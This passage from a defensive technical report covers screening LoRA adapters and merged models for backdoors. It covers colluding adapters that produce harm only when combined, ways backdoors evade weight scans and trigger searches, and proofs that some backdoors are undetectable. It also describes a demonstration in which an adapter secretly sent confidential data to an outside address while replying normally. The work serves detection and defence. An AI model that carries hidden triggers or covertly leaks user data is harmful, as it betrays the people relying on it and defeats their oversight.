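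The exact weights matter because small changes can alter the result. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried several settings and, where they don't specify one, report results from the setting that gave the most harmful answers. The merged Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to about 81% of requests with both updates at full scale, but to 20% when they multiplied the combined update by 0.4. When they used DARE to drop 80% of each update, the Llama 3 rate was 14.2%, but the Mistral merge stayed above 63% at every drop rate they tried. Adapters that pass a test at one setting may therefore still produce harmful answers when merged at another.

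As with a single adapter, the last test should come after any conversion to fewer bits, which can change the model's behaviour again.

The requests should also cover each component's specialty. Zhou and Rodolà mixed a Qwen2.5-14B adapter trained on bad medical advice with a harmless adapter at a ratio of 60 to 40. Before mixing, the first adapter had also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The merged model kept only 10% of this general misbehaviour but 37% of the bad medical advice. Someone who tested it with only general questions could easily think the problem had gone.

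When that adapter was mixed in equal parts with one trained on risky financial advice, the combination kept 95% of the general misbehaviour, compared with about 1% when the other adapter was harmless. Testing an adapter in one combination is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

#### Services that switch adapters

Some services keep adapters separate and let each customer choose which to attach. These services have to test every combination they allow. With ten adapters and a limit of two at a time, that means ten single adapters and 45 pairs. Raising the limit to three adds 120 combinations.

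Testing all ten adapters together can miss harm that appears when only some of them are combined. Suppose the base model has a refusal margin of 1.0, adapters A and B each lower it by 0.6, and adapter C raises it by 0.5. With all three attached, the margin is 0.3 and the model refuses. If a customer attaches only A and B, the margin is −0.2 and the model complies.

#### Finding the cause

If a combination fails, the user can leave out each adapter in turn and test the rest. With ten adapters this takes ten tests, instead of the 1,013 needed to test every combination of two or more. If the harm requires two particular adapters, removing either one restores the refusals, while removing any of the other eight changes little.

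Removing one adapter at a time can fail to identify the cause when different combinations of adapters can each produce the harm. For example, three adapters that each lower the margin by 0.6 bring it from 1.0 to −0.8, and removing any one still leaves it at −0.2. The user then has to start from the base model and add adapters back until the refusals weaken.

Choosing the coefficients automatically does not reliably replace these tests. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tried Safety-Aware Merging on their altered models, it gave nearly all the weight to one of the two models, which they count as a failure of the defence. This may have avoided the combined harm, but the user would also have lost the other model's abilities.

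### Which combinations to test first

A user with several candidate merges can first test those most likely to fail, such as merges of adapters that come from one publisher or whose descriptions recommend using them together. Ding expects an attacker to present colluding adapters as a matching set, because the attack works only if somebody combines them. But an attacker could publish under several names, so different publishers are no reason to skip the test.

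Adapters that each weakened refusals slightly should come next, since small losses can add up. This ordering helps catch accidental damage but would have missed Ding's adapters, most of which looked at least as safe as the base model.

A mismatched base model is another reason for an early test, and it takes seconds to check. An adapter's configuration file normally lists the model it was trained on. Aharon and colleagues found an adapter advertised for Llama 3.1 whose file listed Llama 3. Including it in a merge lowered the GSM8K score by 21.7 points, compared with 9.2 for a properly matched adapter. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, 66% of those that loaded had such a mismatch. This test measured maths, not safety, but an adapter on the wrong base changes the model in ways its author never tested.

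The size of each update also matters. Aharon and colleagues merged four adapters, one with an overall norm of 16.6 and the others with norms between 1.1 and 1.7. At equal weights, an adapter that large makes up most of the change to the model, so combinations that include it deserve priority in testing, although size is only a rough guide to harm.

Low overlap between updates doesn't justify postponing a test. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combined a model trained to recognise harmful prompts with one trained to refuse them. The two updates were nearly at right angles, yet refusal overwrote recognition in the merged model.

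Leaving an untested adapter out of the merge may also have little effect on performance. When Liu, Je and colleagues combined public adapters with one they had trained for the target task, the choice of public adapters hardly affected performance. Adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well.

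## What screening costs and how much it covers

A checker can run the methods described so far in order, cheapest first. Egler and colleagues reported the cost of an agent audit, but the other prices below are estimates. The estimates assume a base model with about eight billion parameters, a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second, and a judge model that costs $1 per million tokens. Real prices could easily be several times higher or lower.

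### A costed sequence

| Stage | Work for one adapter | Time and money | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weight scan | Compute a few statistics of ΔW | Under a second | Estimate |
| 2. Harmful-request test | Judge answers to 330 harmful and 330 harmless requests | 3 minutes, $0.45 | Estimate |
| 3. Trigger search | Run a phrase battery and the memorisation scanner | 10 minutes, $0.35 | Estimate |
| 4. Agent audit | Let an agent question both models for about 24 turns | Several minutes, $1 | Egler and colleagues |
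| 5. Re-test after merging | Repeat stages 2 and 3 on the merged model | 13 minutes, $0.80 | Estimate |

All the stages together cost about $2.60 and take about half an hour, so someone with a single adapter can run every one. Screening can stop early if the adapter clearly fails a stage, but it should continue after a clean weight scan, because weight statistics worked well on some base models and poorly on others.

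The weight scan takes little compute per file but a lot to set up. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector needed 500 labelled adapters for each base model. Red Hat, a software company, reported in 2026 that training one rank-16 adapter for a model with half a billion parameters took about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, training 500 adapters would take about 50 hours, and the base models used for the detector were four to six times larger.

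The harmful-request test generates 660 answers of 300 tokens each, or 198,000 tokens, which costs about 11 cents in computing. A judge that reads 500 tokens per answer adds 33 cents. The checker also has to test the base model, but only once for all its adapters.

Jailbreak search isn't in the table because it costs far more. Running 40 rounds of PAIR on each of 330 requests takes 39,600 model calls, which cost about $20 at 500 tokens a call. GCG's 82.5 million evaluations would take 46 hours at 500 a second and cost about $90. It makes sense to save these searches for a model somebody is about to deploy.

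In the trigger search, Lelle's phrase battery takes seconds, because each of its 1,260 answers has at most five tokens. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues takes most of the time. It generates 510 texts, then scores each candidate trigger by generating ten tokens for each of three prompts. Assuming 200 tokens per text and 5,000 candidates, it generates about 250,000 tokens, which takes a little over four minutes. The table lists ten minutes because recording attention scores slows the model down.

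Other trigger searches can be much slower. BAIT's running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison of internal vectors needs a fine-tuning run for each adapter it checks, so it suits adapters that already look suspicious.

The $1 price is for an agent that can only read the training data and question both models. It detected 20.3% of attacks, compared with 56.2% for the audit behind the headline figure, at the same 1% false positive rate. Without the training data, the agent detected 1.4%. A typical downloaded adapter comes without that data, so the most expensive of the first four stages may also be the least useful, unless the agent gets leads from another method.

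### From one adapter to a repository

At $1 each, auditing 10,000 adapters would cost $10,000. Auditing all of their roughly 50 million pairs would cost about $50 million.

Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 for each fine-tuning job, so an audit added less than 1% to the cost. Ten thousand such jobs would cost $1.2 million. A company that sells fine-tuning could absorb another $10,000 to audit each model, but auditing every pair would cost over 40 times as much as the training.

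The comparison is less favourable for small adapters that people train at home. Six minutes of training on a rented graphics card costs about 20 cents at the rate assumed here, so a $1 audit costs five times as much as the training. A public hub also has no fine-tuning fee to cover the audit. Someone who uploads many adapters could cost the hub more in screening than they spent on training.

### Why miss rates don't multiply

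It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of separate stages. If one screen misses 40% of harmful adapters and another misses 50%, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of 20%. That is correct only if the misses are independent. In general, for miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share that gets past both screens lies between

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) and min(m₁, m₂)

In this example the range is 0% to 40%. The second screen adds nothing if it also misses every adapter that the better screen misses.

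On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the weight statistic and phrase battery that Lelle tested each caught what the other missed, and Lelle concludes that together they are robust to the choice of phrases. But the weight statistic failed on the 7B model, so the pair doesn't give that protection there. The 7B model also learned the backdoor from less data. Five poisoned examples produced an attack success rate of 58% on it but had no effect on the 1.5B model.

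The screening stages are likely to miss some of the same adapters. A backdoor trained on very few poisoned examples changes the weights less, and the model may be less likely to repeat its trigger. An arbitrary trigger string can also get past both a phrase battery and a search by topic. To measure the overlap, researchers would need to run every stage on the same set of harmful adapters and count those that pass them all.

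Using one method's output as another's input may help more than running them separately. The Harry Potter model generated 512 texts, of which one was relevant, and a scanner that looks for recurring fragments would probably have ignored it. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored all 512 with their comparison of internal vectors, that text ranked second, 7.4 standard deviations above the average. The texts ranked first and third were numbers and arithmetic, so a person would still have had to recognise which one was relevant.

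Adding screens also adds false alarms. If an adapter is rejected when any of four screens flags it, and each screen has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate can reach 4%. Requiring two flags to reject an adapter reduces false alarms but lets more harmful adapters through.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a hub has 10,000 adapters and 10 of them are harmful. This number is invented, but it shows how much depends on rarity. If π is the share of adapters that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

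πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to three screens. The second uses the results of Egler and colleagues' agent when it had only the harmful-request benchmark, and the third is hypothetical.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful adapters caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.2% | 1% | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| 19.4% | 1% | 1.9 | 100 | 2% |
| 56.2% | 0.1% | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |

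Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten helps far more here than any improvement in detection could. At a 1% false positive rate, only 9% of alarms would be real even if the screen caught all ten harmful adapters.

Even if only 5% of alarms are real, the screen is still useful if somebody follows them up. It narrows 10,000 adapters to 106. Running ten more audits on each of those would cost about $1,060. Having a person then spend half an hour on each file would take 53 hours, which could easily cost more than the audits. Repeated audits remove only the false alarms that come from chance. A harmless adapter with unusual content, such as the protein model described earlier, may look suspicious every time.

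Passing the first screen only modestly lowers the chance that an adapter is harmful, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,300. About 4.4 harmful adapters would remain among the 9,894 that passed.

### What a clean result can rule out

If the true rate of some event is p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

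p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Clean result | Rate in question | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful answer to 330 requests | Harmful answers | 0.9% |
| No false alarm on 50 clean adapters (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | False positives | 5.8% |
| No false alarm on 13 clean models (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | False positives | 21% |

A false positive rate of 5.8% would mean about 580 false alarms on the hub of 10,000 adapters, and 21% would mean about 2,060. The actual rates may be lower, but the tests were too small to rule these out. One of the 13 clean models, a Llama-2 chat model, came close to a false alarm. The scanner proposed a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, which made the model's answers to unrelated questions unusually similar and left its score just under the cut-off.

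A screening tool must check 299 clean adapters without a single alarm to show, with the same confidence, that its false positive rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The clean adapters must also resemble the files that people will screen.

The 0.9% limit also applies only to requests like those on the list. A model with a backdoor that works every time can still give 330 clean answers to requests without the trigger.

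### Theoretical limits on detection

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves results of this kind under standard cryptographic assumptions.

In one result, the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find an input on which the backdoored and clean models differ, a tester would in effect have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is computationally infeasible. This argument applies to a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that verifies signatures.

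Another of their results covers testers who have the weights, but only for much simpler models. In their main example, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only the next layer. An attacker can choose the "random" numbers to hide a backdoor, and no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random ones.

These theorems apply only partly to language models. The signature argument gives good reason to doubt that any set of prompts could certify an adapter as free of backdoors. But a LoRA adapter can only make low-rank changes to existing matrices, not add new components to the network, and the checker can compute those changes exactly. The result about hidden weights doesn't cover this case, so the proofs don't establish that an attacker could hide a backdoor in an adapter from someone who inspects its weights.

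The backdoors in the experiments described earlier also differ from the cryptographic ones because the models learned them from examples. Many responded to partial triggers, and some repeated their training data. A signature-based backdoor would have neither weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give up formal guarantees so that their scanner can handle many models. The theory rules out a universal behavioural test, but it doesn't make ordinary backdoors harder to detect.

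### What hubs and vendors check

Hugging Face, the main public hub, scans every file for malware each time somebody uploads a change, and warns users if a file is unsafe (*Malware Scanning*). A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge does not mean the file passed.

Much of this effort concerns pickle, an older file format that can run code on a user's computer when it is loaded. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub lists the outside functions each pickle file would import, and advises users to load models from people they trust and rely on signed uploads. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs who criticised the hub's scanner for using a blacklist of dangerous functions, which won't include new threats.

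Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, add their own scans. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages say that Protect AI's tool catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other files, and that JFrog's analyses any code it finds inside weight files, because such code isn't always malicious. In *4M Models Scanned*, Protect AI says it has scanned four million models on the hub since October 2024. This is the vendor's own count of models scanned for file exploits.

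None of these descriptions mentions testing how a model behaves. Many adapters now use the safetensors format, which stores numbers and a short description but no code to run. A backdoored adapter in that format can pass a malware scan because it contains no malware. Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its model catalogue, but its announcement of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner treats behaviour hidden in weights as a separate problem. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and warns that it may miss some triggers, including those that developers insert to identify their own models.

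OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* warns that a malicious LoRA adapter can compromise a sound base model, and that attackers can exploit model merging to bypass reviews. In one of its scenarios, someone merges a supplier's vulnerable adapter into a model on Hugging Face. It recommends extensive red-teaming, especially for the buyer's intended uses, because an attacker can fine-tune a model to score well on published safety benchmarks.

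The OWASP entry also states that static inspection of models offers little assurance. This is reasonable as a general warning, although weight classifiers did well on familiar kinds of backdoor. OWASP doesn't specify how many tests to run, what detection rate to require or how to re-test a merge, so two organisations could both follow the advice and do very different amounts of checking.

Red Hat has a sales interest in its recommendations, but it also provides a demonstration. The company reproduced another group's attack, in which an adapter sent confidential drug data to an outside address while giving the user a normal reply. The test used a harmless stand-in for the email tool. The model leaked data on the two prompts that contained confidential-looking material and behaved normally on the two that didn't. The trigger was a topic, so searching for a fixed phrase would not have found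 it.

Red Hat says its products can reduce this risk by blocking servers that let anyone load a new adapter while the model is running, restricting which programs can contact the model, and enforcing these rules across many machines. The company gives no detection or false positive rates. The controls mostly limit which adapters can be loaded. If an organisation approves a backdoored adapter, restricting which programs can contact the model won't stop that adapter from misusing an email tool it already has permission to use.

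Red Hat's advice that is more relevant to screening is to test each adapter before it goes into production, using prompts that should not lead to any tool use and prompts with confidential-looking content. These tests would have caught the adapter in the demonstration. But its claim that nobody scans safetensors files for viruses conflicts with Hugging Face's statement that it scans every file.

### Signatures and provenance

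OWASP and Red Hat both recommend file hashes and signatures. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string, and changing even one number in the file produces a different string. A publisher can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the file hasn't changed since the key's holder signed it.

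Red Hat advises organisations to keep approved adapters in a private store and request them by hash, because a name like "latest" can later point to a different file. This protects against attacks in which somebody replaces a popular adapter after it has passed its tests. The hash also ties test results to an exact file, so a checker can tell whether an earlier audit still applies.

A signature can't show that an adapter behaves well, because someone who trains a backdoored adapter can sign it too. OWASP notes that attackers can also take over a supplier's account or create one with a similar name. An attacker who takes over an account and also has the signing key can produce a valid signature.

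The merged model is a new file with a new hash, so the signatures on its parts don't cover it. Whoever does the merge can record the hashes of the base model and every adapter, the merging method, the weights and the numerical precision, then sign that record along with the new file's hash. For DARE, the record also needs the random seed. Someone else could then repeat the merge and compare the results. A small mismatch wouldn't prove tampering, since different hardware or software can round sums differently.

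OWASP also recommends keeping an inventory of components. The owner of a merged model may not remember which adapters went into it. If somebody discovers a backdoor in an adapter months later, the inventory shows which merged models contain that adapter.

Red Hat suggests recording who trained an adapter, on which base model and with what data. Signing a description of the data doesn't verify that the description is accurate. If the author publishes the data, an auditing agent can read it, but an author who wants to hide a backdoor can publish a clean dataset with a valid signature instead of the data actually used.
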